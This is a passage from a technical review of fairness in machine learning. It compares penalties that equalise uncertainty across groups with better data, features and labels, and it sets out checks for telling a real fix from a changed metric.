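Similar designs have been tried in medicine. *Ethical AI for Healthcare Systems* (2025), for example, combines federated training with an evidential network to detect Alzheimer's disease. Doctors mainly need a model's uncertainty to decide which predictions to check, and equal uncertainty across groups can be the wrong aim for that. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) argue that a model which performs worse on an under-represented group should report more uncertainty about that group, though Kuzucu and colleagues would call a model that does so unfair.

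Suppose a model assesses 100 patients in each of two groups. It is right about 95% of easy cases and half of hard ones, and group A has 40 hard cases to group B's 10. If the hard cases have the highest uncertainty, a doctor who reviews the 50 patients the model is least certain about sees every hard case, and the model is 95% accurate on the remaining patients in both groups. Now suppose that training equalises the groups' uncertainty, so the doctor reviews the 25 most uncertain cases from each group. Fifteen of group A's hard cases then go unreviewed, and the model's accuracy on unreviewed patients falls to 86% in group A while remaining 95% in group B.

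Mehta and colleagues measured this effect directly by setting aside more and more of the most uncertain predictions and checking whether the accuracy gap between groups shrank among the rest. They compared ordinary training with two common ways of closing performance gaps. One balances the data so that each group supplies the same number of images, and the other, GroupDRO, re-weights the groups' losses. They did not train on an uncertainty gap.

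One of the three tasks was to classify 24,947 images of skin lesions into eight types, with patients grouped as under 60 or 60 and over. With ordinary training, the accuracy gap between the groups was large at first but narrowed as uncertain predictions were removed, as it should if the uncertainty estimates are useful. Balancing the data made the initial gap smaller but lowered accuracy for both age groups. The gap then widened as uncertain predictions were removed, leaving the model less fair on the patients it was confident about. GroupDRO was slightly more accurate than ordinary training, but it did not give fair uncertainty estimates across all the lesion types either.

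Another task was to outline brain tumours on 260 scans, with large and small tumours as the groups. As before, balancing reduced the initial gap for the whole tumour, but the gap grew as the researchers removed uncertain parts of the image. For two smaller regions of the tumour, the gap did not grow, but the outlines got worse for both groups.

Part of this damage may come from lost data. Mehta and colleagues balanced the groups by leaving images out, which cut the skin-lesion training set from 19,152 images to 14,502 and the brain-scan set from 198 to 60. A model trained on only 60 scans could have poor uncertainty estimates whatever the proportions of the groups. Balancing by re-weighting would have separated the effect of balancing from the effect of losing data. GroupDRO, which re-weights and keeps every scan, behaved much like ordinary training on the brain scans.

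Fairness training can also raise epistemic uncertainty without the developer noticing. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied predictive multiplicity, where models with similar accuracy give conflicting answers for the same person. They showed that fairness methods designed only for accuracy and equality between groups can make these conflicts more common, even while the developer's measures of both look good.

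For example, suppose that a bank's models all reject 40 very similar applicants, and a fairness rule then requires each model to approve any ten of them. If each model picks at random, each applicant has a 25% chance of approval from each model, and two models disagree about a given applicant 37.5% of the time, whereas before the rule they never disagreed. In an ensemble of these models, this change would count as extra epistemic uncertainty about the decision, although the bank has the same records as before.

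A penalty on the epistemic gap pushes the models' predictions for the less certain group closer together. Long and colleagues instead propose combining the outputs of several models that have been through the fairness method, and prove that this makes predictions more consistent. Averaging ten independently trained models cuts the variance that comes from random choices in training to a tenth without training the models to agree, and it leaves the disagreement that comes from the data.

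### Better estimates without a penalty

Some researchers have worked on the uncertainty estimates themselves instead of trying to reduce the gap between groups. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) built a benchmark from ten datasets that fairness researchers commonly use, five with yes/no outcomes and five with numerical ones. They want an uncertainty estimate to be consistent, meaning that a small change in the training settings hardly affects it, and calibrated, which here means that the estimated variance matches the actual variance of outcomes among people with the same features and group.

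Neither requirement involves equality between groups, and a penalty that closed a gap caused by real noise would violate the second. Rosenblatt and Witter note that consistency alone would be too weak, because a model that always reports zero uncertainty is perfectly consistent.

For yes/no outcomes, the simplest method did best on the two tests together. It trains a model on log loss and takes √(p(1 − p)) as the standard deviation. More elaborate methods, which train many models and count how their yes/no votes split, were neither consistent nor calibrated. Votes show whether the models agree on the decision, but little about whether the outcome is predictable. For example, if ten models all give an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, all ten vote yes and the vote-based uncertainty is zero, but the true standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. The vote-based methods were not designed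 to estimate a variance, which partly explains their poor results.

Rosenblatt and Witter also tested abstention, in which the model declines to decide when its uncertainty is high. Abstention reduced errors but did not reduce the imbalance in outcomes between groups, even with the better estimates. It can even increase that imbalance. Suppose group A has 50 clear approvals, 30 unclear cases and 20 clear rejections, and group B has 30, 30 and 40. If the model approves half the unclear cases, the approval rates are 65% and 45%. If it abstains on them, the approval rates among the remaining cases are 71% and 43%, so the gap grows from 20 points to more than 28. Removing uncertain cases narrowed a gap in accuracy for Mehta and colleagues' ordinary model, but a gap in approvals has different causes.

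In the result most relevant to the penalty, Rosenblatt and Witter found that, for numerical outcomes, consistent and calibrated estimates reduced the disparity between groups without any fairness term in training. They measured that disparity by extending statistical parity, which requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in each group, to cover predictions together with their uncertainty.

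Some of that reduction may come simply from predicting a distribution instead of a single number. Suppose a model predicts an exam score of 50 for everyone in one group and 55 for everyone in the other. These single-number predictions don't overlap. If each prediction is instead a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the two curves overlap by about 80%. A standard deviation of 40 would raise the overlap to 95%, so a model could also do well on such a measure by exaggerating its uncertainty. The calibration requirement prevents this by tying the width of the curve to how much the scores actually vary.

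## What does reduce the uncertainty, and by how much?

A developer with a good uncertainty estimate knows how large the problem is, but reducing the uncertainty means changing its causes. Chen and colleagues proved that a group's average error is the sum of noise, bias and variance, so the gap in error between two groups is the sum of their gaps in each. A better-suited model reduces bias, more records reduce variance, and better features or labels reduce noise.

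The bank's model predicts how much borrowers repay, in thousands of dollars. With heavy regularisation, it typically predicted 7.5 for the small group, whose true average was 5. The table shows the expected squared error for that group after various changes, ignoring any error added by fitting an extra feature.

| Change | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6.25 | 0.01 | 10.26 |
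| Twice the records | 4 | 4.59 | 0.01 | 8.60 |
| A feature that halves the noise | 2 | 6.25 | 0.00 | 8.25 |
| No regularisation | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 4.20 |
| No regularisation, twice the records | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| No regularisation, and the feature | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.10 |

Most of the error is bias, so fixing the model reduces it far more than anything else does. That leaves an error of 4.20. Adding the new feature removes half of that, while doubling the records removes only 0.10.

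For yes/no decisions, variance can instead lower the error. Suppose that models trained on different samples give an applicant the wrong answer 70% of the time. More data of the same kind might make them all agree on that wrong answer, raising the error for that applicant to 100%. Chen and colleagues account for this by subtracting variance wherever the typical prediction is wrong.

A developer can estimate variance with a bootstrap. Noise and bias are harder to estimate because both are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which is usually unavailable, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when the developer compares two models. If a more flexible model lowers a group's squared error from 0.30 to 0.25 while the variance rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the bias must have fallen by 0.08. More records could then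 reduce the variance.

If the noise differs between two groups, Chen and colleagues show that no model can have equal expected error for both without new information or extra bias or variance. In the earlier example, 70% of applicants repay in the first group and 90% in the second, and the best predictions are wrong for 30% and 10%. Without new information, the bank could equalise the error rates by reversing a random quarter of its decisions in the second group, which would raise that group's error to 30% without reducing the first group's.

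### How many more records?

The standard error of an estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many records. If 80% of a group repay, increasing the records from 20 to 80 cuts the standard error from 8.9 percentage points to 4.5, and increasing them to 320 cuts it to 2.2. New records reduce the error most in groups that have few. A hundred more would cut it from 8.9 points to 3.7 for the bank's group of 20, but only from 1.8 to 1.6 for its group of 500.

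A model with many features has no such simple formula, so Chen and colleagues train it on samples of increasing size and fit a learning curve to each group's error:

error = α n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records, and α, β and δ are constants that the developer estimates for each group. More records reduce the first term but not δ. Halving the first term takes 2^(1/β) times as many records, which is four times if β is 1/2 and sixteen times if β is 1/4. Suppose two groups have these error rates:

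| | 100 records | 400 records | 1,600 records | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Group B | 30% | 25% | 22.5% | 20% |

Group A's error fell by 10 points and then by 5. If the improvement keeps halving with each fourfold increase in records, later falls of 2.5 points, 1.25 and so on will add up to another 5. The same calculation gives group B a limit of 20%, so more records would help B much less and leave a gap of 10 points between the groups.

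Such predictions are sensitive to small changes in the measured error rates. If group A's last error rate had been 14% instead of 15%, the predicted limit would have been 5%; at 16%, it would have been 13%. Chen and colleagues also showed that the limit is hard to estimate from small samples, using an artificial example in which they knew the true noise. And δ includes any bias that remains with unlimited data, so the curve alone doesn't show whether a group is unpredictable or the model fits it badly.

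On the Adult census data, Chen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 records instead of 1,000 cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) by 40%. With the full training set, the model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, a gap of 6 points, though the women's figure had a margin of error of 6.4 points. From fitted curves, they estimated that the gap would be about 4 points with unlimited data.

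The gap in false positives was already 7.8 points with the full training set, and the predicted limit was 8 points, so more records of the same kind would evidently not narrow it. One method of estimating noise gave a lowest achievable error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so noise could explain much of the gap.

They also predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted limits were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that more data could close the gap. But it is hard to believe that the text determines the rating almost perfectly, as limits that low would imply. In a more convincing test, the researchers fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same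 number. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's, so targeted collection can remove such a gap, at least with the linear model in this test.

### Better features and fuller files

Chen and colleagues used clinical notes to predict deaths in intensive care. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The learning curves suggested that data from more patients would not help, so the researchers recommend adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories instead.

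To decide where new features are needed, they look for clusters of people in which the groups' error rates differ most. In the Adult data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but 16% of the men. In all other jobs, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of the men. They suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since the existing features may explain men's salaries better than women's. Sometimes a developer only has to stop discarding information, as with the D-Vlog recordings cut off at 596 seconds.

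Blattner and Nelson, who traced about half of the accuracy gap in credit scores to the contents of credit files and very little of it to the scoring model, also estimated what equal information would change. They modeled a mortgage lender who sees a credit score and other signals but not an applicant's true risk. Nobody observes how rejected applicants would have repaid, so they used the extra loans that American banks approve just before a Community Reinvestment Act examination, in which regulators check whether a bank serves its local community. These loans go to people whom the banks would otherwise have narrowly rejected. The more their default rate exceeds the average borrower's, the more information the lender's screening contains.

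By this method, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. A simplified example shows what that does. Suppose that creditworthiness has the same distribution in two groups, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2.2 in the second. A lender who combines the score with the group's average should give the score a weight of

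1 / (1 + noise variance)

which is 0.50 for the first group and 0.17 for the second. The lender would estimate that an applicant who scores 2 points above average is 1.0 above average in the first group but only 0.34 in the second. If it approves everyone whose estimate is at least 0.5 above average, it approves 24% of the first group and 11% of the second, though the groups are equally creditworthy. (If the threshold were 0.5 below average, the second group would have more approvals, because fewer of its members would look like bad risks.)

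Blattner and Nelson simulated a market in which the scores were equally precise for every group. Disparities in approval rates and in the efficiency of lending decisions fell by up to about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants corrected rejections of people it would have been efficient to lend to. The simulation held everything else fixed, including differences in default risk, and left out interest rates, so it isn't a forecast. The improvement comes from scores that predict default better, so giving every score the same stated margin of error wouldn't produce it, because the lender would have no new information.

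Fuller files may not close all of the gap. Blattner and Nelson could not attribute part of it to the contents of the files, and that part was concentrated among people with no recorded defaults. They think it may come partly from differences in how lenders report defaults and partly from default being harder to predict in some groups.

### The limit that missing values impose

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* separates unfairness due to the data (aleatoric discrimination) from unfairness due to training (epistemic discrimination). It measures the first by the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach under a given fairness requirement with unlimited data and computing power, and the second by how far an actual classifier falls short of that limit.

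To test the effect of missing information, the researchers erased features from the Adult and COMPAS data. Each feature had a 10% chance of being erased for men or white defendants, and a 10%, 50% or 70% chance for women or Black defendants. The researchers then filled each gap with the feature's most common value. They trained and tested on the full datasets so that sampling error from having too few records could not explain the results.

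As more values went missing, the limit fell. A leading fairness method could reduce disparities between groups, but only with a large loss of accuracy. We would expect this from the split into noise, bias and variance, because the erased features had become noise, and the method could equalise the groups only by doing worse on the group with better data.

Part of the loss may come from how the researchers filled the gaps. In the earlier example, half the applicants had steady jobs and a 90% repayment rate, and half had irregular work and a 50% rate. If the bank fills every missing job type with "steady", it mixes some irregular workers in with the steady ones. It could instead mark those entries as missing. The average noise would be:

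| Job types missing | Filled in as "steady" | Marked as missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| 50% | 0.197 | 0.190 |
| 70% | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| 100% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Marking the gaps recovers a little of the information, but no treatment of the gaps comes close to having the job types themselves.

### Better labels

Labels can be improved by getting several opinions on each case. Suppose that a doctor labels scans as healthy or diseased and is wrong 20% of the time, at random. If three doctors label each scan independently, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

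3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

For five doctors, the majority is wrong when at least three are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If 90% of the scans really are healthy, the extra labels have this effect on the data:

| Labels per scan | Wrong labels | Share labelled healthy | Apparent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 74% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 82% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 85% | 0.12 |
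| Perfect labels | 0% | 90% | 0.09 |

The calculation depends on the doctors making their mistakes independently. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) cites evidence that doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men, and more often mistake it for a mental health condition. If every doctor makes the same mistakes about the same patients, a majority vote of five doctors is wrong as often as a single doctor.

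Even partly shared errors limit the benefit of asking more doctors. Suppose every doctor gets the same 10% of cases wrong and makes independent mistakes on the rest, so each is wrong 20% of the time overall. A majority of three is then wrong 13.1% of the time and a majority of five 11.0%, and adding more doctors can't bring the error rate below 10%. The shared errors can't be detected from disagreement, because the doctors all give the same wrong answer in those cases. Correcting a shared bias takes a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test or the patient's later health.

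### A penalty that corrects for wrong labels

Better data is not the only remedy, because a developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for it. If 74% of scans carry the label "healthy" and one label in five is wrong at random, the true share is

(0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9

No one has to relabel any scans, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the assumed error rate. If the developer assumed that one label in ten was wrong, the same formula would give 0.8.

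Zhang and colleagues built this kind of correction into a training penalty. They want people with the same score to have the same true rate of positive outcomes, whatever their group. Training on the recorded labels can't achieve this when the error rates differ between groups. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people with a certain score have a recorded diagnosis. If the labels are correct in one group but miss a quarter of the real cases in the other, the true rates are 60% and 80%.

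Their penalty is the conditional mutual information between outcome and group given the score. It measures how much a person's group helps to predict the true outcome once the score is known. Two small auxiliary models estimate it during training. One predicts the outcome from the score alone and the other from the score and the group, and the penalty is the difference between their log losses, corrected for the label errors. In the example, with groups of equal size, the first model would predict 70% for everyone, with a log loss of 0.611. The second would predict 60% and 80%, with a log loss of 0.587, so the penalty is 0.024. The penalty is zero when the group doesn't improve the prediction. Unlike an uncertainty-gap penalty, it depends on the labels and doesn't require equal uncertainty for groups whose outcomes are unequally predictable.

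The method makes demanding assumptions about the label errors. The error rate can depend only on the true outcome and the group, so the correction would be wrong if doctors missed heart disease mainly in younger women. The developer must also know the error rates or be able to estimate them, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't be estimated in general without further information or assumptions. Finally, the labels must contain some information about the true outcome. If a sick patient is as likely to be labeled "healthy" as a healthy one, no formula can recover the true outcomes.

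The researchers tested the penalty by corrupting one group's labels in four datasets. In Adult, for instance, they changed 75% of women's positive labels to negative. The calibration gap below is the average difference between a group's true rate and the overall rate among people with the same score.

| Data | Measure | Ordinary log loss | With the penalty | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
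| Adult | Calibration gap | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| | AUC | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.919 |
| Census income, three levels | Calibration gap | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| | AUC | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.854 |
| Bar exam | Calibration gap | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| | AUC | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.838 |
| Local crime rates | Calibration gap | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| | AUC | 0.741 | 0.748 | 0.825 |

On Adult, the penalty moved the calibration gap about four-fifths of the way to that of a model trained on correct labels. On the other three datasets, it moved the gap between a fifth and two-fifths of the way. These improvements were measured against the true outcomes and came from changing only the loss, so the claim that only data helps is too strong.

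However, the experiment relied on clean data. Zhang and colleagues gave the method the true error rates and used correct labels to choose between versions of each model. When they estimated the error rates from the corrupted labels, the penalty still generally reduced the calibration gap, but the gains in accuracy were limited. A model with a small calibration gap can also still be poor. In the same experiment, the model with the smallest gap (0.050) among those trained on corrupted bar exam labels had an AUC of 0.257, which means it ranked people much worse than guessing would.

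Tests on naturally occurring label errors were less informative. In three of four datasets, the calibration gap was below 0.01 even with ordinary training, so the penalty had little to reduce. In the fourth, which covers 856 students, adding the penalty to log loss moved the gap from 0.050 to 0.047, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs.

### Fairness losses against cleaner labels

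The penalty of Zhang and colleagues works because it contains information about how the labels went wrong, which a general fairness loss lacks. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* compares several general fairness losses with a remedy that draws on the better-labelled group. The task is segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an object.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines in half of the women's training labels, leaving the men's correct. Their remedy gives the network each person's group during training so that it can learn the two labelling styles separately. In use, the model treats everyone as a member of the better-labelled group. The fairness losses penalise differences between groups in average predicted probability, in true and false positive rates, or in both.

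The tests also used photographs of cells, where one group had looser outlines, and of skin lesions, where half of the images of darker skin had looser outlines. Each entry gives the percentage overlap between predicted and reference outlines, then the gap between groups in percentage points.

| Training | Faces | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1, gap 5.5 | 91.2, gap 4.4 | 81.7, gap 19.6 |
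| Fairness losses | 92.8 to 93.0, gap 5.6 to 5.8 | 91.9 to 92.0, gap 3.4 to 3.6 | 79.6 to 79.9, gap 13.1 to 13.9 |
| Better-labelled group's style | 96.8, gap 0.5 | 91.8, gap 3.6 | 85.8, gap 6.7 |

On the faces, the fairness losses did nothing useful, while the remedy almost closed the gap and raised the overlap. On the cells, the fairness losses did as well as the remedy, perhaps because the looser outlines were only about 4% larger. On the lesions, they narrowed the gap by about a third but lowered the overall overlap. (The lesions have no single agreed outline, so those figures are the least certain.)

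A smaller run on 8,000 of the face images compared simpler ways of using clean labels. Ordinary training left a gap of 10.7 points, and the remedy reduced it to 6.4. Further training on a few correctly labelled images reduced it to 0.5. (The number of images is 200 in the results table but 1,000 in the text.) Training only on the 2,949 images of men reduced it to 1.3. This presumably worked because the outlines of men's and women's faces follow much the same rules, so it would be a poor strategy for a bank whose groups of borrowers repay for different reasons.

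The remedy also needs a group whose labels are mostly right. When the researchers corrupted 85% of the women's outlines and 65% of the men's, the remedy reduced the gap only from 8.9 points to 7.0.

A developer often has only the flawed labels to test against, and those can make a successful correction look like a failure. In the main face experiment, the remedy cut the gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 when the researchers measured it against the correct outlines, but the gap rose from 11.5 points to 12.0 when they measured it against the flawed, shrunken ones.

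## How can a genuine fix be told from a moved number?

After closing an uncertainty gap, a developer usually has little to look at beyond two averages that used to differ and now match. Better data can produce that result, but so can a penalty that changed only the reported figures. Six checks help tell these apart. Each misses some ways of closing a gap, so the developer needs several.

### See which group moved

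The first step is to record each group's average uncertainty before and after the change, as well as the gap. If extra records closed the gap, the model has become more certain about the group they came from, and its uncertainty about the other group has hardly changed. In the earlier example with repayment rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the second group's reported variance rose from 0.09 to 0.16 although the bank's data on that group had not got worse, so the rise needs an explanation. It may be justified, for example if the original model was overconfident.

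It also helps to examine the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the uncertainty separately. If the epistemic part fell and the aleatoric part rose by about as much, training may only have made the predictions of an ensemble's members more alike. But the direction of change can't show whether a fix is genuine, because scaling up a small group's evidence and collecting more of its records both make the model look more certain about that group.

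### Measure the gap again by retraining

The penalty acts on one estimate of uncertainty, so the developer needs to check the fix with another estimate that was not in the loss. For epistemic uncertainty, the natural choice is to retrain the model on resampled records and measure how much its predictions change.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimate epistemic uncertainty by training a model repeatedly, each time with new random weights on the training records, so that some records count several times and others almost not at all. Their estimate is the mutual information of the resulting predictions, the measure that Fellaji and colleagues also use. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the exact Bayesian value tends to 1 as the number of records grows, provided the model can represent the true pattern.

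For a yes/no outcome, they show that this quantity is roughly the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p). A single repayment rate estimated from n records has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the division leaves 1/(2n), which is 0.025 for 20 records and 0.001 for 500, whatever the repayment rate. A gap in variance between groups, by contrast, also reflects how noisy each group's outcomes are.

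Jain and Bates also split the estimate into a part that comes from resampling the data and a part that comes from the random seed (the network's starting point and the order of the records). An ordinary ensemble measures only the seed part. The resampling part was 11% as large as the seed part on 50,000 photographs of objects, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on 900 images of skin lesions. They conclude that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. Still, the resampling part was relatively largest in the smallest dataset, which is the nearest of the four to a small demographic group. (The four tasks used different networks, so size may not be the reason.)

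This split matters because a penalty can remove the seed part without reducing the resampling part. The developer should therefore treat the whole ensemble as one model, retraining it with its penalty on different resamples of the records and keeping only its average prediction each time. The penalty pulls the members of one ensemble together, but it has little effect on how much the averages differ between ensembles trained separately on different samples. If those averages vary much more for the smaller group, the epistemic gap is still there.

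Retraining also has weaknesses. A resample can contain only people already in the data, and Jiménez and colleagues found that bootstrap estimates were too low. They recommend using several methods that capture different sources of uncertainty.

### Test the predictions on held-out data

Evaluators should compute log loss, calibration and coverage separately for each group, on cases the model hasn't seen. Extra records or better features for a group should lower its log loss. Checking calibration by group shows whether the penalty has given the same score of 0.8 to groups with repayment rates of 0.7 and 0.9.

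Neither measure detects scaled evidence, because scaling leaves every probability the same and makes only the interval around it wrong, as with the bank's rescaled intervals. A single loan can't show whether a rate lies between 0.55 and 0.63, so the developer has to test such an interval on a set of similar applicants.

Good calibration and close agreement don't prove that a model has learned much, either. In Young's experiment, ensembles of eight small networks were trained on a noisy version of the hidden-switch problem, in which no training record reveals the switch's setting. During training, the ensembles' epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The estimate fell without a penalty because every network had learned the same hedged answer. That answer is the best the data allow, so such a predictor "passes every calibration diagnostic".

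### Retrain with half of one group's records

If reported epistemic uncertainty follows the data, removing data should raise it. In an exact Bayesian calculation, going from 12 repayments among 20 borrowers to 6 among 10 raises the variance from 0.0105 to 0.0187. If the penalty is still in the loss, it may limit this increase. Halving the larger group's records instead can reveal more, because a penalised model's reported uncertainty for the smaller group may rise to match, even though that group's records haven't changed.

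De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller version of this test in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, retraining on seven amounts of data from 1% to 100%. They kept the category proportions constant and made more passes over the smaller sets, because the networks otherwise underfitted. A developer who halves a group's records should take the same precautions.

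When de Jong and colleagues split the uncertainty by entropy, the epistemic part fell as the data grew. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) and *JUCAL* (2026) report the same for their own methods, so some estimators pass this test without a penalty. The aleatoric part rose with more data in de Jong and colleagues' experiments, and on average in *JUCAL*, though it should have stayed level. Networks that overfit a small dataset probably underestimate its noise. The developer should therefore run the test on an unpenalised model too, and attribute to the penalty only the difference between the two models' responses.

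An accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty does not always rise when training records are discarded. In the hidden-switch problem, discarding half of them leaves it unchanged. In another of Young's constructions, extra records slightly raised the true epistemic uncertainty, from 0.0115 with 2 records to 0.0145 with 32. An unchanged estimate is evidence against a model only if the discarded records were relevant to the test cases.

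### Flip a known share of one group's labels

The corresponding test for aleatoric uncertainty adds noise of a known size. If a share p of a group repay and the developer flips a random share f of their training labels, the noise in those labels becomes

p(1 − p) + f(1 − f)(1 − 2p)²

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this gives the earlier rise from 0.09 to 0.19, and an honest model's estimate should rise by about as much. With p = 0.6, the same flips raise it only from 0.240 to 0.246, and with p = 0.5 they have no effect. The test therefore works only on cases where the original model was fairly sure of the answer. (Replacing labels at random is milder than flipping them, since half of the replaced yes/no labels stay the same.)

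It also helps to check the group with untouched labels. Suppose that 90% of both groups repay, the groups are the same size, and the developer flips a fifth of the labels in one. A model that keeps the aleatoric gap closed would predict a probability of 0.82 for everyone. Its reported noise for the untouched group would rise from 0.09 to 0.15, although nothing about that group had changed.

When De Jong and colleagues swapped between 0% and 100% of labels, the aleatoric estimates generally rose, as they should. The entropy-based epistemic estimates stayed fairly steady, while those from a rival method rose along with the noise. But *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that some rise in epistemic uncertainty is reasonable, because noisy labels make the boundaries between categories more complex. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures the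 effect as the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty for each percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty. A developer could compare that ratio with and without the penalty.

De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ensemble on a smaller set of photographs. Its aleatoric estimate then followed the amount of data, and its epistemic estimate followed the label noise, both with correlations above 0.9. For a fine-tuned model like this, these two tests can't show which kind of uncertainty a penalty has changed.

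### Sweep the penalty weight

The last check is to train the model with several values of λ and plot the gap against each group's held-out log loss. For the groups with repayment rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the results would be:

| λ | Gap in variance | Log loss, group A (0.7) | Log loss, group B (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.611 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.613 | 0.329 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.629 | 0.351 |
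| Very large | 0 | 0.639 | 0.362 |

Both losses rise throughout, so the penalty is moving both sets of predictions away from the truth. Closing the first three-tenths of the gap raises the losses very little, because log loss is nearly flat around its minimum. A developer who tried only λ = 1 could easily conclude that the penalty was harmless.

When the penalty corrects a mistake, a group's loss falls instead, as it did when 18 of 20 borrowers had repaid by luck. If the gap closes while both losses stay the same, the penalty has changed something that log loss can't measure, and the developer should rely on retraining.

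### Put an interval around the gap

The gap itself varies with the training sample and the random seed, so a single figure may be luck. Panero and colleagues measure this variation for their fairness penalty with a nested bootstrap, which has four steps:

1. Draw a random resample of the whole dataset and split it into a training part and a validation part.
2. Draw a resample of the training part and fit a model with the required level of fairness.
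3. Measure that model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each split, and the whole procedure for many splits.

Panero and colleagues applied the method to 20,800 law students and to 5,855 defendants from COMPAS. Their measure of unfairness is, roughly, how much of what the model explains comes from race, sex and age. They refitted the model 20 times for each of 100 splits of the data, which gave 2,000 pairs of unfairness and accuracy values. The unfairness values centred close to the target, but some were above it, and they varied more for COMPAS.

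A developer who must stay below a limit therefore has to aim lower. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and results vary around the target with a standard deviation of 0.02. Aiming for 0.10 would exceed the limit half the time, and aiming for 0.067 would reduce that to about 5%.

The same procedure works with an uncertainty ratio in place of their measure. If the ratio averages 1.1 over the refits with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will exceed the upper tolerance of 1.2 that Kuzucu and colleagues allow in about 16% of refits. But the interval shows only how steady the reported gap is, so a penalty that closes the gap in every refit will produce a narrow interval around 1, whatever gap the records support. The developer should also save the predictions from each refit, because their spread is the independent estimate that the retraining check requires.

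For large networks, the data should be split before resampling. Panero and colleagues resample first, so copies of the same person can land in both the training and validation sets. If 70% of each resample goes to training, about half of the validation records have a copy in the training set. This hardly matters for a regression with a dozen or so coefficients, but a large network could memorise the copies. Very small groups are a harder problem. The smallest combinations of race and sex in the COMPAS data contain two people, so a resample of one of these groups has a 50% chance of containing the same person twice.

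Roy and Mohapatra (2026), in *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification*, construct an interval without retraining. They study classifiers trained under a fairness constraint by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each record, so the result depends on which records arrive and in what order. In the 2023 version of the paper, they trained one such classifier 200 times from the same starting point and tested it on the same data. The difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions averaged 0.025, but its 97.5% quantile was 0.042.

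Roy and Mohapatra's method trains many copies of the classifier alongside the original in a single pass. Each record updates every copy, but the method multiplies each update by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the copies come to differ much as if they had been trained on different samples. After training, the developer measures every copy's unfairness on held-out data and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. They prove that the spread of the copies approaches the correct spread as the number of records grows.

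The 2023 version covers linear classifiers and gaps in decisions or false positives, not gaps in uncertainty. It should extend to a linear classifier's uncertainty gap, since that gap changes smoothly with the coefficients. It offers no guarantee for neural networks. The interval also omits the sampling error from a small test set, because every copy is tested on the same held-out people. If a group has 60 test people and half receive a positive decision, that rate alone has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

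### Two closed gaps compared

In an invented example, a bank predicts how much each borrower will repay, in thousands of dollars. Groups A and B are each split evenly across the same five occupations, and the model estimates the average repayment for each occupation and group separately. Individual amounts vary around those averages with a variance of 4, which the model estimates correctly. Group A has 20 records, or four per occupation, so its epistemic variance is 4/4 = 1. Group B has 500 records, or 100 per occupation, so its epistemic variance is 4/100 = 0.04.

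One team trains with a penalty, which cuts group A's reported epistemic variance to 0.04 without changing the predictions. Another team collects 480 more records from group A. Both teams report that the gap has closed. The table shows what the checks would find for group A, on average, with unlimited test data.

| | Original | With the penalty | With 480 more records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported epistemic variance | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
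| Reported ratio of A to B | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio from retraining on resamples | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.04 |
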